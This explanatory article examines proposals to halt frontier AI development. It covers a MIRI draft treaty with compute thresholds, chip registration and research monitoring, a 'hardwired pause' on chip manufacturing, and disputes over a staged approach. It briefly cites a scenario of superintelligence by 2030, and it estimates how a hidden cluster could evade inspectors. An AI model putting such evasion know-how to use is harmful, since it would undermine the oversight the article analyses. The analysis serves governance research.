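Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and share an executive council, where each would have a veto. The draft sets these limits on training:

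| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report first, get approval, and use only approved techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Before a run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code, data and estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could examine the data but not take it away.

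Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their locations and chip serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Monitors would watch declared clusters continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use monitors could not verify. Countries could ask for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, a procedure borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

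The limit of 16 comes from a calculation:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

If an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, half of its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. The same formula gives the times for larger clusters, which the table compares with Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easy they are to find:

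| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Can others find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps with great difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With great difficulty |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which foreign intelligence might never notice, could thus break the ban in under two weeks. Domestic police could look for such clusters through sales records and interviews with technicians, but that would not help if their own government were the violator. The low threshold partly makes up for the difficulty of detection. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so one secret run slightly above it would not be a disaster. The same 1,000 chips would need three years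 to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give inspectors that long to find them.

This margin would disappear if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed by as much as years of gradual improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

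They therefore propose restricting research as well. The draft covers research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and the rest would be supervised. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Monitors can't detect an idea from physical signs such as cooling towers, so they would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would suggest forbidden research.

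This is the hardest part of the draft to verify and the most open to abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the power to track researchers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also concede that their numbers are guesses and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

### Would a simpler halt be easier to check?

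Both plans leave millions of powerful chips running, so monitors have to keep distinguishing permitted from forbidden work. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by a group of researchers, proposes a "hardwired pause" that would remove much of that problem. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but would still make chips that can only run approved models, for example chips with a model's weights built into the circuits. The older chips would gradually go out of use.

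Monitors could then concentrate on factories and their suppliers. Only one company makes EUV machines. It ships each one in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and depends on a single German firm for the mirrors. The group thinks the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

A simple rule about what factories may make is probably easier to verify than a ceiling on capabilities. But the existing chips could still train models until they wore out, so for the first few years the pause would need much the same register and inspections as the other plans. It would also seriously hamper researchers in other fields who need chips that can train models. The group suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for them.

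Scher and colleagues considered going further by closing the supply chain and destroying existing chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild the industry, whereas under their draft it could seize its registered chips and start at once. They preferred to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they expect verification to work. That expectation depends on starting early, because they think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. If models become good enough at that research before an agreement, halting new training will no longer be sufficient.

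### The dispute over steps

Nobody expects the two governments to adopt the strictest rules immediately. The Korea Times describes a path it considers realistic, which starts with voluntary pledges between laboratories, moves to independent evaluation, and ends with binding rules and an international body to enforce them. Trager likewise sees the standards body as a foundation for later measures. Scher and colleagues offer a staged version of their draft that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

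In Scher and colleagues' example, countries would register chips in stages, declaring every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could gain experience at the sites that are easiest to find while intelligence agencies looked for the rest. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering in stages would also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

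A step-by-step approach can also stall after the easy steps, since a partial rule can relieve the political pressure that might have produced a full one. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions, as a precedent. But the treaty supports their critics equally well, because underground testing continued for decades and the complete ban that countries signed in 1996 has never come into force.

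Fixed thresholds are another weakness of early rules, because better methods make the same amount of computing more dangerous every year. The draft agreement therefore lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, so either the United States or China could still block a lasting change.

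Some critics doubt that this approach will lead to a treaty. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would gain from restraint but neither dares to slow down first. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, still sees some hope in the Chinese government's fear that uncontrolled AI could threaten social order. Trager sees little chance of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, because the two countries distrust each other too much.

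The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* goes further and calls any such deal with China inherently unverifiable, partly because AI emits no gases that satellites could observe. The article is wrong about large data centres, since satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger show water vapour above the buildings. It is right, however, that no satellite can measure a model's progress and that inspectors would need access that China has not offered.

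The dispute is probably mainly about how much time remains before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that chips secure enough for monitors to check remotely need two to five years of development. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If superintelligence is 20 years away, governments have time to complete each step before beginning the next. If it could come in 2030, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, they would have to develop the equipment, register the chips and negotiate the limits all at once.

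Delaying some steps also does more harm than delaying others. Governments could write standards for auditors about as well in 2030 as in 2027, but if they wait until 2030 to register chips, they might be unable to trace those that have already changed hands several times. None of the European and Californian laws or the White House accord requires anyone to register chips.
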